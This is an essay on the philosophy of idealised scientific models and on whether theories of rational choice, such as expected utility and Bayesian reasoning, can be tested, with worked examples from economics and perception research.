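Several philosophers take seriously the resemblance between idealised models, such as the ideal gas, and fictional characters, such as Sherlock Holmes, neither of which exists. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, describes frictionless planes, infinitely large populations and wholly rational agents as imaginary things that would be physical if they existed. Scientists can investigate them together, and one may discover a property that another had denied. Frigg, in *Models and Fiction*, argues for a similar view and distinguishes presenting an imaginary system, such as a sun and a planet that are perfect spheres, from claiming that it represents something real. Scientists tend to conflate the two. Toon also treats modelling as a kind of make-believe.

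Giere (2008), in *Why Scientific Models are not Works of Fiction*, agrees that models and stories are both products of human imagination. He objects to calling models works of fiction because people use the two for different purposes, and because he worries that the label helps those who attack the legitimacy of science. Only the difference in use bears on whether the label is accurate. *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds* makes this difference more specific by arguing that scientists can de-idealise a model, which nobody can do to a novel. Van der Waals did it when he gave molecules a size. A writer could give Holmes a worse memory, but the new stories would be no more accurate than Doyle's, because Holmes never existed.

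In *Models, Fictions & Realism*, Levy asks how models can give us knowledge of the world if they are fictions, which don't have to be true. One of his examples is a model of the small pits in the lining of the colon where cancers often begin. Martin Nowak and colleagues imagined a single row of cells, which no real colon contains. At each step one cell divides, every cell to its right moves one place along, and the cell at the right-hand end dies. A dangerous mutation anywhere except at the far left is eventually pushed off the end, and the researchers showed that this arrangement makes cancer much less likely.

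Levy offers two answers. On the first, the row of cells is an imaginary object, and researchers learn about the colon by comparing the two. The inventor can imagine any object but cannot decide how well it matches the colon. On the second, the row of cells is an imaginative description of a real colon, and there is no imaginary object. Levy compares this with telling someone that the town of Lecce is on the heel of the Italian boot. The listener forms a true belief about where Lecce is, even though Italy is not a boot.

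Each answer has a difficulty. It is hard to explain how a real thing can resemble something that doesn't exist, and Levy admits that he has no full account of how false descriptions convey truths. Frigg deals with the first by comparing properties. For example, we can say that Morris Zapp, a professor in a novel by David Lodge, is no more conceited than most academics by comparing how conceited Lodge made him with how conceited real people are. Godfrey-Smith doubts that properties nobody has are any less mysterious than people who don't exist. He also considers treating talk about models as a colourful way of stating conditionals, such as "If there were a gas like this, its pressure would be 24.6 atmospheres", but this doesn't explain why a conditional about a non-existent gas is useful.

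A chemist can run a test without settling this dispute. She calculates one pressure, reads another from the gauge and subtracts. All sides agree that she can do this, and would accept that a large enough difference counts against her hypothesis. The philosophical question is what the calculated pressure is a pressure *of*. The ideal law is useful at least partly because real molecules in 25 litres spend nearly all their time too far apart to affect one another.

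### Models with no target

Some idealised systems could not exist even in principle. Biologists often begin with an infinite population that mates at random, and Godfrey-Smith points out that this seems to be mathematically impossible. Every possible mate would have the same probability of being chosen, and these probabilities must add up to 1. With infinitely many mates, they add up to more than 1 if each is above zero, and to 0 if each is zero.

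The usual remedy is to consider a very large finite population instead, which makes the impossible case similar to the 25-litre flask. In the infinite population, a gene variant that has a 50 per cent share and does not affect survival keeps that share for ever. In a randomly mating population of 100 animals, chance typically moves the share by about 3.5 percentage points in a generation; in a population of a million, by about 0.035 points. A biologist can therefore test the infinite model on real animals, even though no population can be infinite. A model of a mind with infinite memory can be tested in the same way, if we know how the errors shrink as memory grows.

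The trouble is greater when a model has no target. Toon discusses the mechanical models that nineteenth-century physicists built of the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. There is no ether, so nothing real corresponds to the models. But the physicists did make a claim about the world, that light travels through such a medium, and the claim was false.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg describes modelling in which nobody makes such a claim, such as work on the Game of Life, which people study for its own sake. A biologist may also study something she knows does not exist. Ronald Fisher remarked that anyone wanting to understand why there are always two sexes should work out what would happen to organisms with three. The results would describe imaginary organisms, but they could support a hypothesis about real ones, for example that a third sex would make mates too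 hard to find. Field studies of how animals find mates could count against that hypothesis.

A theory of generic minds might belong in the same category as the Game of Life, and its theorems might still be correct and surprising. But someone who presents the theory this way cannot use it to predict what people will do unless she adds a theoretical hypothesis about people and accepts that it could be false.

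### Credible worlds

Many economic models seem to fall between these cases. The modeller describes an invented town or market, proves something about it and then draws conclusions about real towns or markets in general, often without naming one. The economist Robert Sugden defended this practice in 2000. Frigg reports that, for Sugden, such models describe "counterfactual worlds" that the modeller constructs. Sugden proposes that we may draw conclusions about the real world from an invented one if the invented one is credible in roughly the way a realistic novel is. The events did not happen, but they could have, given what we know about how things work.

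One of Sugden's main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a chequered board and moved a coin if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even when the rule let coins stay in a local minority, the board usually ended up divided into large blocks of matching coins. The set-up is credible, since people care somewhat about who their neighbours are and sometimes move house. Sugden thinks this gives us some reason to believe that mild preferences produce segregation in real cities. He compares the inference with ordinary induction, in which someone who has studied several cities draws a conclusion about another.

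But a researcher who visits a real city may find that it contradicts her theory, while a modeller who invents one can discard every version of the board that does not produce segregation. If he does, we learn as little about real cities from the segregation on the final board as the French Academy learned about Fresnel's theory from the straight-edge pattern.

Rival models can also be equally credible. Imagine a town where residents don't care who lives next door, but landlords turn away applicants from one group. This town would be segregated too, and most readers would find it at least as believable as Schelling's board. Segregation is about equally probable under either model, so observing it favours neither. A researcher could get better evidence by sending landlords matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group, because unequal replies are much more probable if landlords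 discriminate than if they don't.

A model's credibility is probably weak evidence that it is true. Readers judge a model by their experience of people, and they are more likely to have come across a mechanism if it operates widely. The strength of this evidence depends on how often readers find false models convincing, which hardly anybody has measured. Economists may also find a model credible partly because they have taught similar ones for years. Godfrey-Smith calls learning about the world from literature "a comparatively low-powered phenomenon", and learning from economic models does not seem much more powerful when it relies on credibility alone. Schelling's board works better as a proof of possibility, because it refutes the claim that only strong prejudice could divide a town, much as Lewis thought a convincing story could show that a dignified beggar is possible.

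### What a theory of an idealised mind would need

The numbered argument uses "subject" in two senses. If a theory's subject is the system its definitions describe, then the subject of gas theory is an ideal gas, and chemists can test the theory without observing its subject, because they test it by observing carbon dioxide. If the subject is whatever the theorist claims the model resembles, then chemists do observe it, but a theory of ideal minds may also have a subject that can be observed. Whether it does depends on whether anyone has put forward a theoretical hypothesis about real people or other real minds.

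An idealised shopper, for example, knows the price of everything in every shop and always buys at the lowest. If a great many shops sell the same kettle at prices spread evenly between £20 and £30, this shopper pays £20.

| What the test needs | Ideal gas | Idealised shopper |
|---|---|---|
| A named target | One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in a given flask | People who bought this kettle in Leeds last month |
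| Stated respects | Pressure | Average price paid |
| A stated tolerance | One per cent | Five per cent, or £1 |
| A known direction of error | Calculated pressure too high, because real molecules attract one another | Calculated price too low, because real shoppers don't know every price |

In the shopper's case, the size of the error is more informative than its direction, since nobody can pay less than the lowest price. Someone who visits a few shops at random and buys from the cheapest will pay, on average, £20 plus £10 divided by one more than the number of shops. This is £25 for one shop, £22 for four and £21 for nine. The model becomes more accurate as the number of shops rises, just as the gas model does as volume rises, and it should be accurate to within five per cent for people who visit at least nine shops.

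An economist could use receipts and shopping diaries to test whether ignorance of prices explains the model's error. The test is possible whether or not it is helpful to say that people choose "as if" they knew every price. If buyers who had visited nine shops still paid £25 on average, ignorance of prices would not explain the error. Perhaps they preferred a shop with a better guarantee. The economist could add that preference to the theory, as van der Waals added attraction between molecules, but would then have to predict what happens when every shop offers the same guarantee.

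The diaries matter as much as the receipts because they are a separate source for the number of shops, just as the critical point is a separate source for a and b. Without them, an economist might infer the number of shops from the average price, taking £25 to mean one shop and £22 to mean four. Almost any average between £20 and £25 would then fit the theory, and the receipts would no longer test it.

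## Whether the theory of a consistent chooser rules out any behaviour

The idealised shopper is easy to test because her model specifies that she wants to pay as little as possible for a kettle. The general theory of choice in economics requires only that a chooser's preferences be consistent, so she may want anything, even to pay more than she has to. Some critics conclude that the theory has no content, because a theorist can always describe wants that would make a person's behaviour consistent.

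### Expected utility

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that a chooser prefers the outcome with the higher number. If she doesn't know which outcome an action will have, she can weight each number by its probability. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is

EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if she does *a*, and the sum includes every possible outcome. To maximise expected utility, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains, is always to choose the action for which this average is highest.

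Suppose a traveller has a 70 per cent chance of catching her train if she takes the bus and a 95 per cent chance if she takes a taxi. If she goes by bus, catching the train has a utility of 10 for her and missing it has a utility of 0. The taxi fare lowers each utility by 2. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the taxi has 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 2 = 7.5, so she takes the taxi.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. These numbers need not measure pleasure or money. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Sufficiently small changes in probability must not overturn a strict preference. The last condition, *independence*,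 requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

AI Impacts illustrates the problem with circular preferences. A woman prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If she has an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She then has an apple again and three pence less. No utility function over fruit fits her preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than itself.

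### A utility function for any behaviour

The theory rules out no behaviour if utility can depend on everything that happens along the way. Suppose the woman enjoys a round of swaps and would happily pay three pence for it. Her behaviour is then consistent, and any other behaviour can be made consistent in the same way.

Let a *history* be a complete record of what a chooser has observed and done, and let a *policy* be a rule that fixes her next action after every possible history. Take any policy, however strange, and define utility over complete histories as follows:

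U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Someone who follows the policy can only produce histories with a utility of 1, whatever happens by chance and whatever other people do, so her expected utility is 1. No history has a higher utility, so no other policy can do better, and the policy maximises expected utility. The same proof works for every policy because it uses no facts about the policy. A function that gives all histories the same number would also work. Every action then has the same expected utility, so even someone who chooses by tossing a coin maximises it.

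The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the first construction, which others had given before him, against the argument that a very intelligent system would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* discusses his example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. The robot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitching and 0 to anything else, yet nobody would say it has a goal.

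If utility may depend on the whole history, the claim that someone maximises expected utility doesn't make any action more probable than another, so no observation of their actions can count for or against it.

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson reached a similar conclusion about his own subject in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012), which separates the claim that people maximise money or other explicit payoffs from the claim that they maximise utility. Experiments have refuted the claim about payoffs. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real players often turn down small ones. This doesn't refute the claim about utility, because a defender can say that these players also value fairness.

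Hodgson argues that even inconsistent choices could not refute the claim about utility. A diner who prefers steak to fish on one visit and fish to steak on the next may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is all the circumstances of the choice. Some circumstance always changes between two choices, so a defender of the claim can always attribute a reversal to E.

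This argument proves less than the construction with histories. A physicist who stretches the same spring twice also does so in slightly different circumstances, since Jupiter has moved, but she tests her theory of springs by assuming that Jupiter's position makes no difference. An economist can likewise assume that a diner's taste in food doesn't depend on the day of the week. That is an auxiliary assumption, and Hodgson himself compares the problem to Duhem's. He also doesn't think that the theory is true by definition or necessarily useless. People might not be maximising anything, and models that assume they are can make testable predictions, but only with further assumptions.

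### Limits on what counts as an outcome

One reply to Shah is that the construction treats every difference between histories as something a person could care about. Suppose we instead group histories into outcomes by what people plausibly care about, such as which fruit the woman ends up with and how much money she has left, and assume that she prefers more money to less. Her three swaps then contradict the theory, because she could have kept her apple and her three pence. The assumption about money is necessary because someone indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without being inconsistent.

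Limiting utility to final outcomes rules out some sensible preferences. A hiker may want to have walked the whole of a coastal path, and her final location doesn't show whether she walked or took the bus, so her utility has to depend on how she got there. A theorist who imposes the limit is therefore making a claim about a particular chooser, which may be true of a currency trader but false of a hiker. That claim is part of what Giere calls a theoretical hypothesis.

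*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* focuses instead on whether a utility function helps anyone to predict behaviour. A programmer could predict the robot with a few words of code that print "twitch" again and again. A program that simulates the world and searches for the behaviour with the best consequences would be far longer and no more accurate. But we can usually predict a chess program's moves better by supposing that it wants to win than by working through its code on paper.

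This makes the theory useful for some systems and pointless for others, but whether a system has a goal then depends partly on who is predicting it. Shah replied that many people with no technical training can best predict a laptop's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a goal. We can learn something about their knowledge of laptops from this, but hardly anything about what the laptop will do next.

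### Goals and mistakes

The chooser described so far makes no mistakes. Real people do, so it is also hard to tell from their behaviour what they want. Suppose a father loses to his young daughter at draughts every evening. He may want to win but play badly, or he may be losing on purpose.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts. A *reward function* scores actions by how well they serve her goals, and a *planner*, which contains all her skill, bias and error, turns the reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The father's play is therefore compatible with every goal he might have.

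More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If the father beats all his friends, we can still suppose that he wants to beat his daughter too but his planner fails whenever he plays her.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person has no goals and acts by rote. In another, every action she takes is rewarding in itself and she always takes the most rewarding action, as in the earlier example with histories. In a third, she hates everything she does and always does what she hates most.

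These pairs are simple because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A sensible account of the father has to contain more, including which of his moves are mistakes. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from one in which the goals and the planner are both reversed.

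The results about simplicity are less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict these claims to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has defined what makes a language reasonable.

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually limit the planner, often by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are otherwise random. The father's long run of defeats would then be strong evidence that he wants to lose. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people repeat the same mistakes, and a researcher who assumes random errors will take a habitual mistake for a preference. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or planners that he cannot get from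 behaviour alone. They suggest that people must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about who is acting irrationally.

### Two shopping trips

Economists who study shopping usually limit the utility function instead. They assume that it depends only on the quantities a buyer gets, that more is better and that her tastes stay the same throughout the study. With these limits, two purchases can be enough to refute the theory.

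A buyer has £10 to spend each week on rice and beans. In the first week rice costs £1 a kilo and beans cost £2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans.

| | Cost of 2 kg rice, 4 kg beans | Cost of 4 kg rice, 2 kg beans |
|---|---|---|
| First week | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| Second week | £8 | £10 (bought) |

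In the first week she could have bought her second basket and had £2 left. With the full £10 she could have bought 5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans, which is more of both than the second basket contains. Since she chose the first basket instead, it must have at least as much utility as this larger basket, and so more than the second basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the second week implies that the second basket has more utility than the first. No stable utility function that increases with quantity can satisfy both conditions.

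The economist may still have to consider auxiliary assumptions. Perhaps the buyer had a guest in the second week who dislikes beans. An experimenter can make such explanations less plausible by asking for both choices in one sitting.

With more than two purchases, a contradiction may appear only in a circle of three or more. One purchase *beats* another if the buyer could have afforded the other basket at the time, and *strictly beats* it if she would have had money left. A theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 implies that a finite record of purchases fits some stable, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no circle in which each purchase beats the next and at least one does so strictly.

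Afriat also expressed the condition in numbers. The record fits if and only if we can find a utility Uᵢ for each basket i, and a positive number λᵢ for the value of an extra pound at the time, such that for every pair of purchases

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at the prices of purchase i − amount spent on purchase i).

For the rice and beans, this requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

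The theorem also shows that shopping records cannot separately test one part of the theory. Economists often assume that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. Afriat showed that any finite record that fits an increasing utility function also fits one with this property. So no such record can contradict the assumption about mixtures without also contradicting the rest of the theory, which is falsifiable.

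### How inconsistent a buyer is

Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over many choices, so economists also measure how far a buyer is from consistency. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the largest share of her budgets that we can count without finding a contradiction in her choices. It is 1 for a perfectly consistent buyer. Each of our buyer's baskets cost £8 at the prices where she bought the other. If we count only £8 of her £10 budget each week, neither basket strictly beats the other and the contradiction disappears. It returns if we count any more than £8, so her index is 0.8.

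The index provides the stated tolerance that a theoretical hypothesis needs. An economist might predict, for example, that buyers will score at least 0.95. But whether a high score supports the theory depends on how often other kinds of buyer would get one.

Suppose a buyer chooses at random, with every basket costing exactly £10 equally likely. In the first week she can buy anything from 0 to 10 kilos of rice and spend the rest on beans. Her basket would cost less than £10 at the second week's prices only if it contains less than 3⅓ kilos of rice, which has a probability of one third. Likewise, her second basket would cost less than £10 at the first week's prices only if it contains less than 3⅓ kilos of beans, which also has a probability of one third. She contradicts herself only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

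So a buyer with no stable preferences would pass this test eight times in nine. Since a consistent buyer always passes, a pass favours consistency over randomness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 to 1. The random buyer's index is also misleadingly high. It is 1 when she passes and averages about 0.83 when she fails, so it averages about 0.98 overall.

We can improve the test by having buyers choose several times at each set of prices and counting them as inconsistent if any forbidden circle appears.

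| Choices at each set of prices | Probability that a random buyer passes | Likelihood ratio from a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 29 to 1 |

A useful test needs prices that change enough for each budget to include something that the other excludes. If prices stay fixed while the buyer's income changes, and she always spends all of it, she can afford all her poorer baskets when she is richer but none of her richer baskets when she is poorer. Her choices then cannot form a circle, so she will pass however many times she shops.

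Passing a consistency test also doesn't show that a buyer weighed up utilities. Someone who always spends half her money on rice and half on beans, out of habit, makes consistent choices. Her purchases maximise the quantity of rice multiplied by the quantity of beans, though she may never have thought about it.

In 2014 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published a test of this kind on more than a thousand adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person chose 25 times how to divide money between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied. The computer then paid out one of the accounts, with an equal chance of either. The participants' efficiency index averaged about 0.88, so removing their contradictions would have meant cutting their budgets by about 12 per cent on average.

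That is lower than the random buyer's 0.98, but only because two shopping trips give a buyer so few chances to be inconsistent. The proper comparison is with random choices from the same 25 budgets. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) mention in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* that an earlier experiment by Choi and others compared real participants with random data in this way, and researchers have since given this kind of test to language models. The Dutch study also found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This is some evidence that the index measures more than how people respond to an unfamiliar task on a screen, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people rich.

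### Restrictiveness

Many theories of choice have no equivalent of Afriat's theorem, so nobody knows exactly which behaviour they forbid. Fudenberg and colleagues measure this by simulation. They invent sets of data at random, subject to a few basic conditions such as that people prefer more money to less, and see how closely the theory can fit each set. The *restrictiveness* of a theory is the average of

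(error of the theory's best fit) ÷ (error of a simple baseline with nothing to adjust)

over all the invented data. A theory that can fit anything scores 0. One that hardly ever improves on the baseline scores close to 1.

They pair this with *completeness*, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the theory achieves on real data. A good theory scores highly on both, because it fits what people do and would not have fitted most of what they might have done.

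The first application concerns gambles with two possible prizes. Participants in an experiment had reported the sure sum they considered just as good as each gamble, and the baseline predicts that this sum will equal the gamble's average winnings. One of the theories is expected utility, with a single number for how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Another is *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people also treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

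| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, one adjustable number | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, two numbers for probabilities only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, three numbers | 0.95 | 0.29 |

In this form, expected utility rules out most of the invented data and much of the real data too. The fullest version of prospect theory fits the real answers almost as well as possible, but it would have fitted invented answers fairly well too, so its success is less impressive than a completeness of 0.95 suggests. Leaving out the number for the appeal of money makes the theory much more restrictive and only slightly less accurate.

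These scores depend on how the researchers invent the data. When Fudenberg and colleagues made small changes to the distribution they drew from, prospect theory's score of 0.29 varied between 0.17 and 0.41. The older measure, proposed by Reinhard Selten in 1991, is the fraction of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. It needs no baseline, but a theory with a few adjustable numbers fits almost no data set exactly, even if it comes close to all of them.

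Economists consider some values of a theory's adjustable numbers more plausible than others, which restrictiveness also leaves out. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, treats the values that earlier studies support as part of each theory and doesn't adjust them to the new data. She finds that the equations exclude little conceivable behaviour, while the plausible values exclude most of the rest. With values drawn from earlier studies, prospect theory keeps 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted to the data, and expected utility keeps 85 per cent. A rival theory based on disappointment keeps only 3 per cent, so nearly all its apparent success came from adjusting the values to the data.

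*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) applies the measure to prediction methods that have no stated equations, including language models. On the same kind of gamble, a language model that answered directly and an AI agent that wrote and ran code predicted people's answers almost equally well, but the agent was much better at fitting invented answers. A version of prospect theory with two adjustable numbers predicted about as well as either method and was substantially more restrictive than both.

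### Allais's two choices

The table assumed a particular formula for the utility of money. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a test that doesn't need one. He asked readers to imagine two choices between prizes in francs.

| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people first choose A over B, because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune, and then D over C, because a 10 per cent chance is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times larger.

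Write u₅, u₁ and u₀ for the utilities of 500 million, 100 million and nothing. Someone who prefers A to B has

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Someone who prefers D to C has

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. The opposite choices, B and C, lead to a contradiction in the same way. Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the theory, made the choices Allais expected and later decided that those choices were a mistake.

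The derivation assumes that utility depends only on the sum received. Someone might feel much worse about getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed 100 million than about getting nothing from C or D. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. As with the fruit and the groceries, the theory can be refuted only if we say what utility may depend on.

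### How often people violate the theory

For decades many economists regarded Allais's pattern as well established. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the pattern a fragile finding.

Violation rates vary widely between experiments. In a manuscript version, Blavatskyy and colleagues list an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 59 per cent of 75 people made Allais's pair of choices and nobody made the opposite pair. In one by John Conlisk, with 236 people, the figures were 44 and 7 per cent. These are among the strongest results they list. At the other extreme, in Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller's laboratory experiment with small prizes, only 4 of 79 people violated the theory in either direction when the money was imaginary, and 6 of 74 did when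 it was real.

A violation rate means little unless it is compared with what random answers or mistakes would produce. People who tossed a coin for each answer would violate the theory half the time, but they would make the two forbidden pairs of choices about equally often. People who maximise expected utility but slip equally often on both questions would also make the two pairs about equally often. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 44 people made one pair and none made the other, a result that such slips would be very unlikely to produce.

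Blavatskyy and colleagues identify six features of an experiment that might matter:

- the size of the prizes
- whether the money is real
- how the experimenter presents the options
- whether the participants are students
- how close the middle prize is to the largest
- how the riskier option divides its extra probability between the largest prize and nothing

Experimenters have found that Allais's pattern is likely when the prizes are large and imaginary, the middle prize is close to the largest, and the probabilities are stated directly instead of through a gamble described in stages. In Allais's example, option B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and puts 10 of them on the largest prize and the other one on nothing. When experimenters split that probability equally between the largest prize and nothing, the opposite pattern tends to be more common.

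Any such experiment tests the theory together with choices about the experiment's design, as Duhem would have expected. But those choices can't explain every failure of the theory. If people maximised expected utility over money, the way an experimenter described a gamble would make no difference, provided they understood it. The results fit a theory that is nearly right for simple choices with small prizes and badly wrong elsewhere. Those choices count as a limited domain, like that of the ideal gas law, only if economists can use these six features to predict the theory's failures in new experiments.

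The common-ratio effect is similarly sensitive to experimental design. Suppose someone prefers a certain £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. If we divide both probabilities by four, she should prefer a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of £4,000, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger (taking the utility of nothing as 0). Many people switch to the larger prize. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the size of the effect depends systematically on the design.

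### Evidence other than choices

All of these tests rely on what people choose. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economists should use no other evidence, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, a theory in which the father who loses at draughts wants to win but makes mistakes would have the same content as one in which he wants to lose and succeeds.

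Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, disagree with both claims. Scientists have often found ways to observe things that earlier generations could only speculate about, so economists have no reason to decide in advance what counts as evidence. What people say, how their bodies respond and what happens in their brains could all be relevant. The content of a theory can also go beyond the evidence for it. For example, archaeologists use the pots they dig up to support theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List think that preferences and beliefs are real features of people that economists can learn about indirectly, as physicists learn about electrons.

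This also answers part of Hodgson's argument, which relied on utility being unobservable. If preferences are real states of a person, we may be able to measure them in more than one way and check whether the measurements agree. If an economist suspects that a player rejected a low offer out of a concern for fairness, she can ask him why he rejected it, or look for signs of anger when he receives it. If none of the players who rejected low offers mentioned fairness or showed anger, the explanation would be doubtful, even though it fits every choice they made.

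What the father says doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. If he tells his wife that he lets their daughter win, his remark supports that explanation only if he usually tells her the truth. The theorem doesn't cover evidence about how he reaches his decisions, because it concerns only the resulting policy. A planner that ignores all goals and one that compares moves by their chances of winning may produce identical games, but they work differently. If a draughts program had lost all those games, a programmer could read its code and find out whether it was searching for moves that win or moves that lose.

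## Testing the ideal Bayesian reasoner against human perception and judgement

Nobody can read the father's brain as a programmer reads code, and unless we know what he wants, we can't say which of his moves at draughts are mistakes. Psychologists who study perception avoid much of this difficulty by setting the goal themselves. They show someone a faint word on a screen and ask her to name it. Because they know the word and her goal, they can calculate how well the best possible reasoner would have done and compare her performance with that.

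The ideal reasoner is usually *Bayesian*, named after Thomas Bayes. It starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In perception tasks, psychologists call such a reasoner an *ideal observer*.

### How efficiently people read a word

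Suppose the word is one of 26, all equally likely, and the experimenter adds random light and dark speckle to every point on the screen. The ideal observer has a perfect copy of each word, compares the screen with each copy point by point, and picks the word with the smallest sum of squared differences. Even this method makes mistakes if the word is faint enough, because the speckle sometimes makes one word look more like another. The ideal observer therefore has a threshold, which is the faintest word it can name correctly, say, half the time.

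Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, define a person's *efficiency* as the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the person's. Someone with an efficiency of 1 per cent therefore needs 100 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or ten times as much contrast, because energy rises with the square of contrast. Dividing by the ideal threshold removes the part of the difficulty that any observer would face. People detect a simple striped pattern or a short tone with an efficiency of about 20 per cent, but identify printed or spoken words with an efficiency of only about 1 per cent.

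In 2003 Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore used efficiency to find out whether practised readers recognise a familiar word as a whole or letter by letter. If the number of possible words is fixed, the ideal observer needs the same total energy for a long word as for a short one. Each letter of the long word can be fainter because the ideal observer adds up the evidence from all the letters. A reader who recognised words as wholes could do the same, and her efficiency would not depend on word length. A reader who must first identify each letter needs every letter to be visible by itself, so her efficiency should fall as words get longer.

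It fell almost in inverse proportion to length. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* fits one line to these results and those for single letters in various fonts and alphabets. For words in Courier, the line gives the following figures.

| Letters in the word | Efficiency | Energy needed, as a multiple of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 38 |
| 8 | 1.4% | 71 |
| 16 | 0.7% | 134 |

The exact figures depend on the set-up. In their own test of ten four-letter words, Dubois and colleagues found an efficiency of roughly 1 per cent rather than 2.7 per cent. But the decline in efficiency with word length is hard to reconcile with the idea that people read words as wholes. Pelli, Farell and Moore found the same handicap even with the five most common three-letter words in English.

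The experiment tested a claim about readers and used the ideal observer as the standard of measurement, so readers' poor performance was not evidence against the ideal observer. Nobody can do better than the best possible use of the information, so if readers' efficiency had exceeded 100 per cent, the experimenters would have had to look for a mistake in the calculation or for information it left out, such as speckle that repeated from one trial to the next.

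### A parcel that feels like 10 kilos

Other psychologists make the bolder claim that people's judgements come close to those of the Bayesian reasoner. This is a theoretical hypothesis in Giere's sense, and whether anyone can test it depends on how much the psychologist is free to adjust.

Suppose a postal worker picks up a parcel that feels like 10 kilos. Parcels on her round weigh 6 kilos on average. How heavy should she think it is? The answer depends on two *variances*. A variance measures how widely a quantity is spread, as the average squared distance from its mean. Call the variance of parcel weights V₁ and the variance of the errors in her sense of weight V₂. If both spreads follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

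estimate = (V₁ × 10 + V₂ × 6) / (V₁ + V₂).

The more parcels vary, the more she should trust her hands. The less reliable her hands are, the closer she should stay to 6.

| Variance of parcels | Variance of her errors | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9.2 kg |
| 4 | 4 | 8 kg |
| 1 | 4 | 6.8 kg |

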